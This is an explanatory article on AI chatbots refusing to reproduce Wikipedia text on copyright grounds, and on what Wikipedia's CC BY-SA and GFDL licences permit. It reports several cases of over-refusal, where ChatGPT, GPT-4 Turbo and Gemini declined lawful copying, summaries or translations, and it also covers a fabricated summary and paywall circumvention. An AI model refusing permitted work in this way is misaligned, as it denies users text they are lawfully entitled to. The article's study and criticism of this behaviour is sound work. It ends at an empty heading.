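# Why Language Models Refuse to Reproduce Wikipedia Text on Copyright Grounds, and What Its Licences Allow

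## What happens when a model is asked for a Wikipedia article

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can discuss almost any subject that Wikipedia covers. But when a user asks for Wikipedia's own text, a model will sometimes decline and cite copyright. The text is under copyright, but the volunteers who write it publish it under an open licence, a standing permission for anyone to copy, change and share it on stated conditions. A refusal on copyright grounds therefore withholds text that the volunteers have already agreed to let people copy.

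The simplest request is "Give me the full text of the Wikipedia article on X." This asks for verbatim reproduction, which means output that repeats all or a substantial part of an existing text word for word. The response depends on the model, the company that runs it, and where the model gets the text.

### What the user gets back

Models often reproduce a Wikipedia article, at least when the user supplies the text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,121 Wikipedia pages on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each request was "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a page. Average rates of explicit refusal ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the model. These figures exclude failures without an explicit refusal, which the study examined separately, so the models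 returned somewhat fewer than the remaining 96 to 99% of pages in full.

A refusal that cites copyright is the easiest failure to spot because the reply includes a reason. That reason may not be what caused the refusal, since a model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text. Dai and colleagues do not assume that the explanations are accurate.

An unrequested summary is easier to mistake for help. *SHIELD* (2024), a paper on keeping copyrighted text out of model output, lists the stock phrases that mark a refusal and notes that in copyright cases the model often supplies a summary instead. That may be enough for a reader who wants the gist, but someone who wants to quote the article, translate it or check its wording still needs the original text.

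Other answers start well and then stop. In some of the replies that Dai and colleagues collected, the model agreed to repeat the full text, broke off partway and invited the user to ask for more, so the user at least knew that something was missing. In the forum thread *Sagan's Blue Dot bug*, a developer reports asking GPT-4 and a later preview version to recite Carl Sagan's well-known passage about the Earth seen from space. Both almost always stopped mid-sentence, at the words "everyone you've". The developer suspected an overzealous repetition detector. An output filter (software outside the model that checks generated text and can stop it) could also cause this, and the cutoff alone isn't enough to tell which it was.

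The worst result for the user is invented text that passes for the article. *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, by the programmer Simon Willison, describes one such case. Patel, an editor at the news site The Verge, gave ChatGPT the address of an article he had written and asked for a summary. The Verge blocks ChatGPT's browsing tool, so the model couldn't read the article and made up the entire summary. Patel could tell because he had written the article, but a reader who asks for the Wikipedia article on an unfamiliar subject lacks the knowledge to spot an invented one.

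### Where the words come from

The model may take the text from memory, from a web page that a search tool has just fetched, or from the conversation, if the user has pasted the article in. The risks of the request depend on which source the model uses.

Memory is the least reliable of these. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2025) explains that developers train models partly by exposing them to large quantities of existing writing. Wikilegal's *Copyright Analysis of ChatGPT*, a note from the Wikimedia movement, which runs Wikipedia, lists the encyclopedia among the texts used to train ChatGPT. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, and doesn't store the documents themselves. Even so, a model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text from those parameters, which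 researchers call memorisation.

Language models can memorize long passages. *One Hundred Examples of GPT-4 Memorizing Content from The New York Times* (2023), an exhibit in the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, shows GPT-4 reproducing large parts of articles when given a snippet from the start of each. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found large parts of some books in models whose parameters anyone can download.

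Models recall text unreliably, however, and nothing in the output shows where recall fails. Wikipedia's essay on large language models and copyright, which volunteer editors wrote as advice for one another, gives an example. ChatGPT produced real lyrics when asked for those of David Bowie's "Moonage Daydream", but when given the song's opening lines, it continued with lines that nobody seems to have published. A model asked for a Wikipedia article from memory could likewise reproduce the real text, invent text, or switch from one to the other partway through. Because Wikipedia's editors keep revising their articles, even perfect recall would return an old version.

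A search tool removes most of that uncertainty. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds web pages that match the query, adds their text to the prompt, and asks the model to answer from them. The model can then copy the article's exact words from the prompt. The system may still credit the wrong source, either by citing a page that took the text from somewhere else or by attributing words to a real source that doesn't contain them.

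A model can raise a copyright objection even when the user has pasted in the text and wants something done with it, such as a translation or a tidier layout. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, a website owner posting as Halas describes using Google's Gemini to translate pages from their own site. Gemini stopped generating and returned a code that Google's documentation connects with potential copyright violations. The sources it listed as matches were all links to Halas's own site. When Halas asked how to identify oneself as the owner, a reply on Google's developer forum said that there was no way to bypass the behaviour.

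### Permission, exceptions and the public domain

In most countries, authors automatically get the exclusive right to copy an original text as soon as they write it down, without having to register it or print a notice on it. Anyone else needs permission or a legal exception to copy it. Copyright covers the wording but not the facts, which is why a summary is a common fallback, although Wikipedia's essay warns that a paraphrase can stay too close to its source.

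Fair use is the broadest exception to copyright in the United States. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. It will usually allow a reviewer to quote a paragraph but not a website to repost the whole article. The test depends on circumstances that are often missing from the conversation with a model, such as what the user plans to do with the text.

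An open licence gives everyone permission in advance to reuse a work, so nobody has to ask the author. Wikipedia's main licence for text is Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 (CC BY-SA 4.0). In brief, it requires people who share the text to give credit and to put any changed version they share under the same terms.

A Wikipedia article is under copyright, but anyone who meets the licence conditions may lawfully copy all of it. For a user who wants a copy, it is therefore much closer to a public-domain novel than to a paywalled news story. Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* is in the public domain, so a model could print every chapter without credit or conditions. A newspaper that puts an article behind a paywall sells access to it, and its terms forbid republication. Copyright rules for chatbots exist to stop requests like one that Sadeddine and colleagues take from the New York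 Times lawsuit. In that example, a user tells ChatGPT that the paywall is in the way and asks it to type out the first paragraph of "Snow Fall", a story about an avalanche, and ChatGPT does so.

Free access does not imply permission to copy. Many news sites charge nothing but reserve all rights to copy their text, and their prose can look much like an encyclopedia's.

People confuse these categories too. The Signpost's *In the media* (2024), a column in a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, covered an online argument about whether anyone can plagiarise Wikipedia. Several commentators had confused plagiarism, an ethical matter that universities police, with copyright violation, which goes to the civil courts. The column also pointed out that most of Wikipedia's text is copyrighted, apart from short fair-use quotations and some passages that editors took from public-domain works such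 as a 1911 encyclopedia. Passing off Austen's sentences as one's own is plagiarism but not copyright violation, while doing the same with a Wikipedia article can be both, because its licence requires credit.

### Refusals on record

Few refusals to reproduce Wikipedia text on copyright grounds are well documented. One of the clearest accounts is *ChatGPT's new browsing feature is worse than search engines*, in which the AI news site The Decoder tested the browsing tool that OpenAI relaunched in 2023. OpenAI had withdrawn the tool that July, after it proved able to get past publishers' paywalls and copy entire articles into the chat. The new version gave summaries of at most 100 words. When the tester asked for longer quotations, ChatGPT answered, "I can't provide verbatim excerpts from copyrighted texts due to OpenAI's policy". It treated Wikipedia, and even OpenAI's own blog, the same way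 as a news site.

The tester then asked why it wouldn't copy Wikipedia, given that doing so is legal. The reply didn't dispute the law, but said that training had taught the model to give information in a "summarized, rephrased, or synthesized manner". This restriction made the answers less accurate, or at least didn't prevent an error. Wikipedia's article on Hurricane Walaka said that the storm kept its peak intensity for six hours, but when asked about the duration, ChatGPT replied that the article didn't include this information, a question it could have answered by quoting the sentence.

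That case involved a fetched page. For pasted text, the best evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who collected the models' responses between July and September 2025. They quote one copyright refusal from OpenAI's GPT models, which said that it "can't repeat that entire text verbatim due to its length and copyright policies". They call such refusals "overly cautious" because Wikipedia's licences explicitly permit reproduction with attribution, but they add that models do not typically supply the attribution. AI researchers call this over-refusal, which means declining a lawful and harmless request.

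The team did not count copyright refusals separately, so it is harder to say how often they happen. Explicit refusals of every kind averaged 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5, so the copyright share must be smaller than that. Length was the reason given in about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals, yet in more than 380 instances the model repeated an article longer than one it had refused as impractical. Legal concerns, a category that includes defamation and classified information as well as copyright, appeared far more often in GPT-5's replies than in GPT-4.1's.

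GPT-4.1 also changed its answer between rounds on 173 of the pages, repeating the text on one date and refusing on another. The licence on those pages hadn't changed, so a check of its terms doesn't explain the different answers.

Most of the other evidence concerns public-domain books, government documents and software licences. Works that US federal employees write as part of their jobs have no copyright inside the United States, so they raise even fewer questions than Wikipedia does. In *ChatGPT-4 responses about non-copyrighted material limited to 90 words*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that GPT-4 cited its guidelines and copyright when it refused to summarise public government materials in more than 90 words. Another participant replied that the model has no reliable way to know what is copyrighted. The user suggested checking whether the document came from the agency's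 official website, and was told "No."

*Refusal to work with "Copyrighted Material" in 4-Turbo (0125-preview)?*, from the same forum, describes a stranger case. The developer gave a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo the transcript of a public court hearing and asked how many employees a certain company had, which didn't require verbatim reproduction. In four attempts, including one whose prompt stated that no copyright applied, the model gave nearly the same reply, refusing to summarise the transcript "as it contains copyrighted material".

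Developers have made similar complaints about Google's Gemini. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, a developer posting as Martin_Phee reports processing 3,000 PDFs with Gemini 1.5 Flash in a day without trouble. The next day, many requests ended with the same code Halas got, on documents freely available from the US Food and Drug Administration's website. If a company wrote one of those PDFs, it may still own the copyright, even though a federal agency published the document. In *RECITATION stops for random generations or public info*, another developer calls the problem a "universal gemini complaint".

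Forum posts like these can show that a failure occurs but not how often, since people rarely post about summaries that worked. Most also concern models that newer ones have since replaced. But there is more recent evidence of the same caution. In May 2026 freedomben, in *Claude claims the AGPLv3 license violates it's content policy*, reported that Anthropic's Claude could not add a standard open-source licence to a project without triggering a block. In September 2026 Willison compared the system prompts (the instructions a company or developer gives a model before the user's first message) of two Claude versions. The one for Fable 5.1 had a new section, under which Claude does not reproduce "song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles", which, read literally, includes passages from Wikipedia articles.

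## What CC BY-SA 4.0 allows and requires

A rule against reproducing "passages from books and articles" also covers articles whose authors have agreed to copying, as Wikipedia's authors did by publishing under CC BY-SA 4.0. The licence's exact terms are in its legal code, which has eight sections. Creative Commons, a nonprofit, wrote it for anyone to apply to their own work. The one-page summary, *Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 International*, is easier to read, but it carries a notice that it "is not a license and has no legal value".

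In the licence, the "Licensor" is whoever grants the rights and "You" is whoever uses them. The licensors of a Wikipedia article are the volunteers who wrote it. They keep the copyright in what they contribute, according to Wikipedia's copyright policy, *Copyrights*. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, owns none of it, so there is no point in asking the Foundation for permission. "You" could be an AI company, a developer who builds on its model, or the person typing the request. Using the rights counts as accepting the conditions, so nobody has to sign anything.

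Wikipedia moved from version 3.0, which it had used since 2009, to version 4.0 on 7 June 2023, when new Wikimedia Foundation Terms of Use took effect. Creative Commons' *Wikipedia Moves to CC 4.0 Licenses* (2023) explains that the change applied only to new edits, so a long-standing article usually contains text under both versions. Wikipedia's policy offers the text under 4.0 without separating old sentences from new ones. The differences are small for someone copying an article. Version 3.0 also requires them to give the title of the work, and it is stricter about mistakes. Contributors also license most of the text under the GFDL, an older licence, and reusers of that text may choose either one.

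### The permission to copy

Section 2 of the code lets anyone "reproduce and Share the Licensed Material, in whole or in part", which covers a request for the full text of an article. The permission applies worldwide and costs nothing. It is also irrevocable, so an editor who regrets contributing can't withdraw it from people who keep to the conditions. Section 2 also lets anyone make and share adaptations.

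CC BY-SA 4.0 allows copying a whole article on the same terms as a single paragraph, although in one refusal that Dai and colleagues quote, the model gave length as a reason alongside copyright. The amount copied does matter for a newspaper story, because the copier may have to rely on fair use.

The licence also allows commercial use. It doesn't have the "NonCommercial" condition that some other Creative Commons licences have, and the Terms of Use state that businesses may use contributors' text. A company can charge for a chatbot that reproduces Wikipedia articles, or show advertisements beside them. The Wikimedia Foundation also publishes the text for bulk download, and its *License information* lists the same two licences for those files.

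The licence also permits reuse in any medium. Reusers may make the technical changes a new format needs, and under the licence's legal code those changes alone never produce an adaptation. Converting a web page into plain text for a chat window is one such change.

A user who receives Wikipedia text from a chatbot doesn't need the AI company's permission to pass it on, because the original authors automatically offer every recipient the same licence. The licence forbids sublicensing, so the company can't grant the rights in its own name.

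### Fair use and added restrictions

The licence adds to what copyright law already allows without restricting it. Its conditions don't apply where fair use or a similar exception covers a use, so a reviewer who quotes a paragraph under fair use doesn't have to include a licence notice. They also don't apply to an excerpt too short for copyright to protect, according to the Creative Commons FAQ. However, someone who takes many such excerpts can use enough of the work to need the licence.

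Chatbots sometimes decline to give short quotations. The Decoder's tester, for instance, needed a brief factual sentence about Hurricane Walaka. Quoting it would very probably have been lawful in the United States even if Wikipedia had reserved all its rights.

People who share the text may not add legal terms or technical locks that stop recipients from using their rights under the licence. Under Creative Commons' fairly narrow reading of this ban, a site may keep licensed text behind a password or show it only to paying customers, as long as those customers can copy and share what they receive. A company may therefore charge a subscription for a chatbot that reproduces the text, but terms of service that forbid users from republishing any output could conflict with the licence when the output is a Wikipedia article.

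The ban applies to text that someone has already passed on. It doesn't oblige anyone to supply a copy, so a model that declines to reproduce an article doesn't break any condition of the licence. The editors have no claim against the company for the refusal, even if it is unhelpful or its stated reason is wrong.

### Whether a private answer counts as sharing

The attribution and ShareAlike conditions apply only to someone who "Shares" the text. Sharing means to "provide material to the public" in any way that requires permission under copyright law, such as reproduction, public display or distribution. It also includes making material available so that members of the public can access it "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them". Creative Commons confirms in a guide to AI training that both conditions apply only once material is shared publicly.

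Some of Creative Commons' examples seem to support treating a chat answer as private because it goes to one person. People need not credit anyone when they use licensed text personally or circulate it only within their own company. Creative Commons' *ShareAlike interpretation* adds that an office translating a work for internal use can ignore the ShareAlike condition unless it later shares the translation outside.

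Those examples describe people who keep the text to themselves or among colleagues, but the company behind a public chatbot supplies text to strangers. The chatbot answers one person at a time, but Wikipedia's website also sends each page to one reader at a time and is still public. If anyone with an account can ask for an article and receive it whenever they like, the service fits the second part of the definition fairly well.

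A counterargument is that the company has not offered any particular article, since the model composes each reply on request and may never produce that text again. This argument has some force when the model reproduces text from memory, because the company doesn't know in advance what will come out. It has much less when a search tool fetches a known page and the model copies it into the answer.

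Pasted text is different because the user already has the article, and returning it doesn't give the public access to anything. The models that Dai and colleagues tested usually returned Wikipedia pages without credit, but the researchers had supplied those pages, so the omission may not have breached the licence. A chatbot that a firm runs only for its own staff also resembles the office translation.

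The legal code doesn't mention chatbots, and legal writing on how it applies to them is unsettled. Luth (2024), in *The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence*, finds several open questions about how the same definition of sharing applies to AI development. Luth is more definite about model output, and says that output someone can connect to a licensed work would likely breach the licence if it gives no credit. Luth's example is a general-purpose model that translates a protected work without crediting the original.

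A careful company would treat answers from a public chatbot as sharing, which requires a credit and a licence notice. If an answer is private, the company owes no credit, but it may supply the article in either case. Uncertainty about the word "public" is therefore a reason to add a link, but not to withhold the text.

Users who share the answer themselves, for example by posting it on a blog, must also give credit, which is much easier if the answer came with a link. Simply reading the answer doesn't count as sharing, so it doesn't require credit.

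### What counts as credit

Section 3 of the code sets out the attribution condition. People who share the text must keep the following if the licensor supplied them: the authors' names, any copyright notice, the notices about the licence and the absence of warranties, and, where practicable, a link to the original. They must also say whether they changed the text, name the licence, and include a copy of it or a link to it.

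Naming every author beneath each copy would be a heavy demand for an article with hundreds of them. But the same section allows reusers to meet the attribution requirement in any reasonable manner that suits the medium, and suggests linking to a page with the required information. Wikimedia welcomed this wording in *Stepping into the future* (2023), its announcement of the move to 4.0, because linking had already become a common way to give credit.

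Under the Terms of Use, a reuser can credit the authors of a Wikipedia article in any of these ways:

- a link to the article, whose history page lists everyone who has edited it;
- a link to another stable copy that is free to access, complies with the licence and gives the authors equivalent credit;
- a list of all the authors, from which the reuser may leave out people who made very small or irrelevant contributions.

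Contributors accept these forms of credit when they submit their text, so an editor can't reasonably object if a chatbot links to the article instead of naming the editor.

The Terms also require a notice that states the licence and links to it or includes a copy. A link to the article arguably meets this requirement too, since the article page names its licence and the legal code allows a link to a page with the required information. Adding the licence's name takes a few words and avoids the dispute.

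Writing "from Wikipedia" without a link is usually not enough, according to *Legal/CC BY-SA licenses and social media*, a Wikimedia page about images people post online. The credit must also not suggest that the authors endorse the reuser or the product. If an article notes that some of its text first appeared elsewhere, reusers should generally keep that note, because the outside source may have its own attribution requirements.

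Marking changes is harder for a language model than for a person with a copy of the page. Creative Commons counts taking an excerpt, but not fixing a typing error, as a change that reusers should indicate. A chatbot that prints only the first half of an article should therefore label it as an excerpt. When a model reproduces text from memory, it may alter sentences without any sign that it has done so, so the company can't truthfully describe the result as unchanged.

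Linking is also easier when the system has fetched the page. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) explains that a system can cite a page it has just retrieved, but tracing an output to particular training documents is difficult, partly because the same information may appear in many of them. A user who asks for a named Wikipedia article removes part of this difficulty by identifying the source. The model can link to that article even when it writes from memory, but the link doesn't guarantee that the output matches the article's text.

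### Copies, translations, paraphrases and summaries

ShareAlike applies to "Adapted Material", which the licence defines as material based on the licensed work in which someone has "translated, altered, arranged, transformed, or otherwise modified" the original in a way that needs the copyright holder's permission. Not every change therefore creates an adaptation. As a rule of thumb, Creative Commons treats a new version as an adaptation if it builds on the original and has enough creativity of its own to be copyrightable, but the exact line depends on national law.

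Anyone who shares an adaptation must give the usual credit and license their own contribution under CC BY-SA 4.0, a later version of it, or a licence that Creative Commons has approved as compatible. They must link to the licence they choose or include its text, and they can't add restrictions that limit the rights it grants.

The table shows how these rules apply to the kinds of output a user might request, if someone shares the output publicly and no exception such as fair use applies.

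| Output | Credit and licence notice | ShareAlike |
|---|---|---|
| The article, or an extract, word for word | Required | Doesn't apply |
| The same words in a new layout | Required | Doesn't apply |
| A translation | Required | Applies |
| A close paraphrase | Required if it keeps protected expression | Usually applies in that case |
| The facts alone, in new wording | Not required | Doesn't apply |

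An unchanged copy stays under its existing licence. Placing it beside unrelated material doesn't make the whole an adaptation, so a chatbot can reproduce an article and add its own comments without putting those comments under CC BY-SA. If the model works the article's sentences into a new essay, the essay may be an adaptation, and ShareAlike would then cover the new writing too.

Translation is the clearest adaptation, since the definition names it. Creative Commons reasons that nobody can separate the translator's work from the original, so both must be released under ShareAlike terms. A user who has a model translate an article for their own reading has no obligations under the licence. If they publish the translation, they must credit the article, state that the text is a translation and apply the licence. Some countries may not recognise copyright in machine-produced wording. There,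 the publisher may have no rights of their own to license, but the editors keep their rights in the original article.

Close paraphrase is the most difficult case. Wikipedia's policy tells editors that they may read a copyrighted work and restate its ideas in their own words, as long as they don't follow the source too closely. The same principle applies when other people rewrite Wikipedia's text. A model that rewrites an article sentence by sentence using synonyms has probably kept much of the authors' expression, even if no long run of words survives.

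A model may rephrase a text to avoid quoting it, as ChatGPT did for The Decoder's tester. This may reduce the legal risk with a newspaper article, but with a Wikipedia article, a close rephrasing can increase the obligations, because a shared verbatim copy needs only attribution while a shared adaptation must also carry the licence. Quoting the article exactly, with a link, is the simpler way to comply.

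A summary that takes only the facts doesn't have to meet either condition. Copyright doesn't protect facts, and contributors to Wikipedia also waive the separate rights that some legal systems give to the makers of databases. Under the Terms of Use, anyone may therefore reuse the facts "freely without attribution". Citing the source is still good practice, and Wikipedia's policy describes restating a work without citing it as legal but unethical. A shortened article that keeps the original sentences is an extract and needs credit.

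### Breaches and the 30-day cure

A reuser who breaks a condition loses the licence automatically and without warning. Any further copying needs another legal basis, such as fair use. The rights return automatically if the reuser corrects the breach within 30 days of discovering it. After that, the reuser needs an author's express permission, and downloading the article again doesn't provide a new licence.

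Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its chatbot has been showing Wikipedia articles without credit. If it corrects the problem by 31 March, its rights under the licence return from the day of the correction. It is less clear how the company could correct answers that users have already received, since it can't add a link to text that someone has copied into a document. The copyright holders can also still seek remedies for the earlier breach. Version 3.0 has no automatic reinstatement, so the oldest sentences in an article don't have this protection.

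The company's breach doesn't end its users' rights. The authors offer the licence to each user directly, and users can rely on it if they give credit when they share the text.

The volunteers who wrote an article would have to enforce its licence, since each owns part of the text and they never transferred their copyright to the Foundation. Luth raises this as a problem for proposals to use Wikipedia's licence against AI developers, because it is hard to say who could bring a case over a text with so many owners. That difficulty doesn't make it lawful to leave out credit.

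### Material outside the licence

Some material on a Wikipedia page doesn't belong to the volunteers, so they can't license it. Quotations are the most relevant example for a text model. An article about a song may quote a few lines of the lyrics under fair use, but those lines remain under the songwriter's copyright. Wikipedia's policy requires editors to mark such passages as quotations, so readers can usually identify them. Anyone who copies the article has to rely on fair use, or an exception in their own country's law, for the quoted words.

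A chatbot that reproduces the whole article keeps the quotation among the same commentary, which should help a fair use argument. This won't settle the matter everywhere, because copyright exceptions differ between countries and the reuser's purpose may differ from Wikipedia's. Even so, the problem affects only the quoted lines and is no reason to refuse to reproduce the rest of the article.

Images have their own licences, listed on their description pages, and some appear on Wikipedia only under fair use. This rarely affects a request for text. CC BY-SA doesn't cover trademarks, so it doesn't allow a company to use the Wikipedia logo for its product. It also doesn't cover privacy or publicity rights, which could matter if someone reused a biography in an advertisement.

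Text that editors sometimes copy from books or websites without permission is harder to deal with, because the page may not show that it was copied. Other editors delete such text when they notice it. Until then, it appears under a licence notice that doesn't apply to it, and copying it is a copyright violation, according to Wikipedia's policy. An AI company can't rule this out for any given article, and neither can a teacher printing one for a class. Both bear the risk under the licence, because the licensors offer their text "as-is" and don't guarantee that it is free of infringement.

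## The GFDL and Wikipedia's change of licence

Until June 2009, the GNU Free Documentation License (GFDL) was the only licence on Wikipedia's text, and reusers may still choose it for most articles. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), a nonprofit that promotes people's right to use, study, copy and change computer programs, designed the licence for software manuals because it believed that anyone allowed to change a program should also be allowed to change its manual. The current version is the *GNU Free Documentation License v1.3* (2008).

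The GFDL was designed for software manuals, but Wikipedia had few alternatives when it started in 2001. *Wikimedia Licensing Policy Change* (Hietanen, 2009) describes the GFDL as the leading licence for open content at that time. Creative Commons didn't launch until the following year. The FSF also recommended the GFDL for works of instruction or reference in general. But many of its terms assume a book with a title page, a publisher and a short list of authors, while a Wikipedia article has no covers and can have hundreds of authors.

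### What the GFDL permits and requires

The GFDL gives much the same freedom as CC BY-SA. Anyone may copy a text word for word in any medium and sell, lend or publicly display the copies. Anyone may also change or translate the text and distribute the result under the GFDL. Both licences therefore allow people to reproduce a whole Wikipedia article, but the GFDL requires much more to accompany the copy.

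A complete, unchanged copy must include the copyright notices, the notice that places the text under the GFDL, and the GFDL itself, which is about 3,500 words long. These add a few pages to a thick manual but can easily be longer than a short article. *License for Manuals*, guidance for the FSF-supported GNU operating system, allows a single short document to use a permissive licence instead, to save space. Richard Stallman, then the FSF's president, wrote in the mailing-list thread *Re: GDB Manual* (2003) that he thought someone could make a reference card from a GFDL manual but would have to distribute "a little booklet" with it to hold the licence.

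Further rules apply to anyone who distributes more than 100 copies. Printed copies must carry any cover texts, which are short passages that the work's authors require on the front or back cover. Copies in a form that people can't easily edit, such as paper, must come with an editable version or the address of one online, which must stay available for at least a year after the last copy is distributed. The rule about editable versions would apply to a publisher who prints a book of Wikipedia articles, but probably not to a chatbot, because the licence lists plain text among the editable formats.

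Modified versions have to meet fifteen lettered requirements. The new version needs a different title, unless the original publisher permits the old one. It must name the people responsible for the changes and at least five of the original's principal authors, or all of them if there are fewer. It must also keep the "History" section, which records the title, year, authors and publisher of each version, and add an entry for the new version. If the original has no such section, the person who modifies it has to create one.

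The GFDL also lets authors designate "invariant sections", which nobody may alter or remove. These can cover only side matters, such as the authors' relationship to the subject or their political views on it. Invariant sections and cover texts rarely matter for Wikipedia, because contributors license their own text without either. However, Wikipedia's content reuse policy, *Reusing Wikipedia content*, warns that some text from outside sources may include them.

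The requirements that matter for Wikipedia are the full licence text, the authors' names, the history and access to an editable copy. The reuse policy suggests that a prominent link to the article may partly meet the requirements for author credit and an editable copy, but this is the Wikipedia community's interpretation and not part of the licence. The policy also encourages reusers to supply the authors' names and an editable copy themselves, because the Wikimedia Foundation doesn't guarantee to keep either.

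Contributors don't specify a version of the GFDL, so a reuser may follow any version the FSF has published. Version 1.3 makes it easiest to recover from a mistake. Someone who breaks its terms and then stops gets their rights back provisionally, and permanently if the copyright holder doesn't notify them of the breach within the next 60 days. If they do receive a notice, and it is their first from that copyright holder, they can still keep their rights by fixing the problem within 30 days.

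### Version 1.3 and the 2009 vote

By 2007 the GFDL was making it hard for Wikipedia to exchange text with other sites. Many of them used CC BY-SA, and each licence required adaptations to keep that licence, so nobody could merge a GFDL article with a CC BY-SA one and satisfy both. *FSF Releases New Version of GNU Free Documentation License* (Lee, 2008) quotes an FSF engineer who called this incompatibility "an obstacle to moving material back and forth". The Wikimedia Foundation couldn't change the licence by itself because the volunteers owned the copyright, and it wasn't practical to find them all and ask permission.

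Wikipedia's contributors had released their text under version 1.2 of the GFDL "or any later version", so the FSF could get around this problem by adding a permission to a new version, which would also apply to text already on the site. The Wikimedia Foundation asked for such a permission in late 2007. The FSF released version 1.3 on 3 November 2008, with a new section that allowed the operator of a public wiki (a website that anyone can edit) to republish its GFDL text under CC BY-SA 3.0.

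The Free Software Foundation's *GFDL v1.3 FAQ* explains the permission's two cut-off dates. Operators had to make the change before 1 August 2009, because the FSF wanted each wiki to choose a licence and keep to it. Text first published under the GFDL outside a wiki qualified only if someone had added it to a wiki before 1 November 2008, two days before the FSF released the new version. Otherwise, people could have pasted any GFDL manual into a wiki to relicense it under CC BY-SA. Text with invariant sections or cover texts didn't qualify at all.

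The Foundation then held a vote on the change, open to people who had made at least 25 edits to its projects before 15 March 2009. The proposal was to add CC BY-SA and keep the GFDL. It also required authors to accept a link to the article as sufficient credit, as The Signpost (2009) reported when voting opened.

Voting ran from 12 April to 3 May. Creative Commons' *Wikipedia community votes 75% in favor of CC BY-SA* (2009) gives the results:

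| Response | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 13,242 | 75.8% |
| Opposed | 1,829 | 10.5% |
| No opinion | 2,391 | 13.7% |
| Total | 17,462 | 100% |

Of the voters who expressed an opinion, 87.9% favoured the change. *Licensing vote results announced, resolution passed* (Phoebe, 2009) reports that the Foundation's board approved the change unanimously less than a day after the results were announced. Wikipedia began using both licences on 15 June.

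Hietanen, a lawyer who had written a doctoral thesis on Creative Commons licensing, doubted that this procedure was legally sound. Tens of thousands of contributors hadn't voted, yet the result changed the terms on their work too. Hietanen gives the example of a writer who released a book under the GFDL in 2003. Someone could have posted a chapter on Wikipedia two years later, and by 2009 that chapter could have been under a Creative Commons licence the writer had never heard of. The GFDL does state that new versions may appear and that they will be "similar in spirit". But Hietanen argues that courts tend to read copyright licences narrowly, and that most European countries have laws against agreements that cover kinds of use unknown when the author signed.

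This objection has little practical effect on someone who wants to copy an article today. It applies only to text from before the change, since later contributors agreed to both licences when they submitted their edits. Hietanen also noted that no contributor had objected strongly enough to complain in the first few months after the change. Even if a court rejected the relicensing of some old passage, the GFDL would still allow anyone to copy it, though they would have to include more with the copy.

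### Why some pages have only one licence

Contributors must still license their own writing under both licences. This keeps the text available to projects that use the GFDL, such as a software manual that borrows from an encyclopedia article. The Wikimedia Foundation's Terms of Use state that reusers "may comply with either license or both". Reusers don't have to register their choice or tell anyone about it.

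Text that an editor brings in from elsewhere may be available only under the Creative Commons licence. For example, an editor who copies three paragraphs from another website that uses CC BY-SA can't also offer them under the GFDL, because the editor didn't write them. The Terms accept such imports but require anyone who reuses the text to follow the Creative Commons licence. Editors may not import text that is available only under the GFDL, because Wikipedia could no longer offer it under CC BY-SA.

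Reusers who want to rely on the GFDL therefore have to check whether a page contains imported text of this kind. The Terms direct them to the page's footer, history and discussion page. The reuse policy also suggests using a version of the article from before 15 June 2009, because all of Wikipedia's text was under the GFDL until then. That version may be badly out of date.

### A 200-word excerpt under each licence

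If someone posts 200 words from Wikipedia's article on Hurricane Walaka unchanged on a public website, and doesn't rely on fair use, one line below the excerpt is enough to comply with CC BY-SA 4.0: "Excerpt from the Wikipedia article 'Hurricane Walaka', CC BY-SA 4.0". The article's title would link to the article and the licence's name to the licence.

The GFDL treats the same excerpt as a modified version, even though every word is unchanged. Its definition of that term covers any work that contains "a portion" of the original, including one "copied verbatim". Read literally, the licence therefore applies its rules for modifications:

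| Item | CC BY-SA 4.0 | GFDL 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Link to the article | Names of at least five principal authors, or all if fewer, and of whoever made the excerpt |
| Licence | Name and link | Licence notice and full licence text |
| Changes | Note that the text is an excerpt | History section with an entry for the excerpt |
| Title | No new title needed | New title, unless the original publisher permits the old one |
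| Publisher | Not required | Name of the excerpt's publisher |
| Editable copy | Not required | Any address the original gives for one |

The GFDL's text alone would be more than fifteen times as long as the excerpt. If the reuse policy is right that a link can partly replace the list of authors, reusers have less to include, but they must still include the full licence with the excerpt.

A complete article is easier to share under the GFDL than part of one. The reuse policy treats an unmodified copy of the whole article as verbatim copying, so the reuser doesn't need to add a new title or history entry. The copy must still include the full text of the licence.

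These requirements would be awkward to meet in a chat answer. A user who asked for one paragraph would also receive several pages of legal text, which the model would have to reproduce exactly. Some companies' output filters may stop a model from printing a standard licence. To name the principal authors, the model would need to work out who wrote most of the article, and the reuse policy recommends a separate authorship tool for this. A model that writes from memory, without access to the article's history, could easily invent the names.

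The GFDL could also be a problem for a chatbot that requires a login, because it forbids technical measures that "obstruct or control the reading or further copying" of copies. Creative Commons allows passwords, but the GFDL's wording is broad enough that it might forbid them.

A company can avoid all of this by choosing CC BY-SA for every Wikipedia article its chatbot reproduces. It then doesn't have to check which pages contain text that isn't available under the GFDL.

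## How written instructions lead a model to refuse

One line of credit is enough to comply with CC BY-SA 4.0, but a model doesn't check an article's licence before it answers. Its reply depends on its training and on the instructions its developers place before the user's message. When those instructions cover copyright, they tend to sort requests by the type of text, such as a song or an article, rather than by what the copyright holder allows.

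### Training, behaviour rules and system prompts

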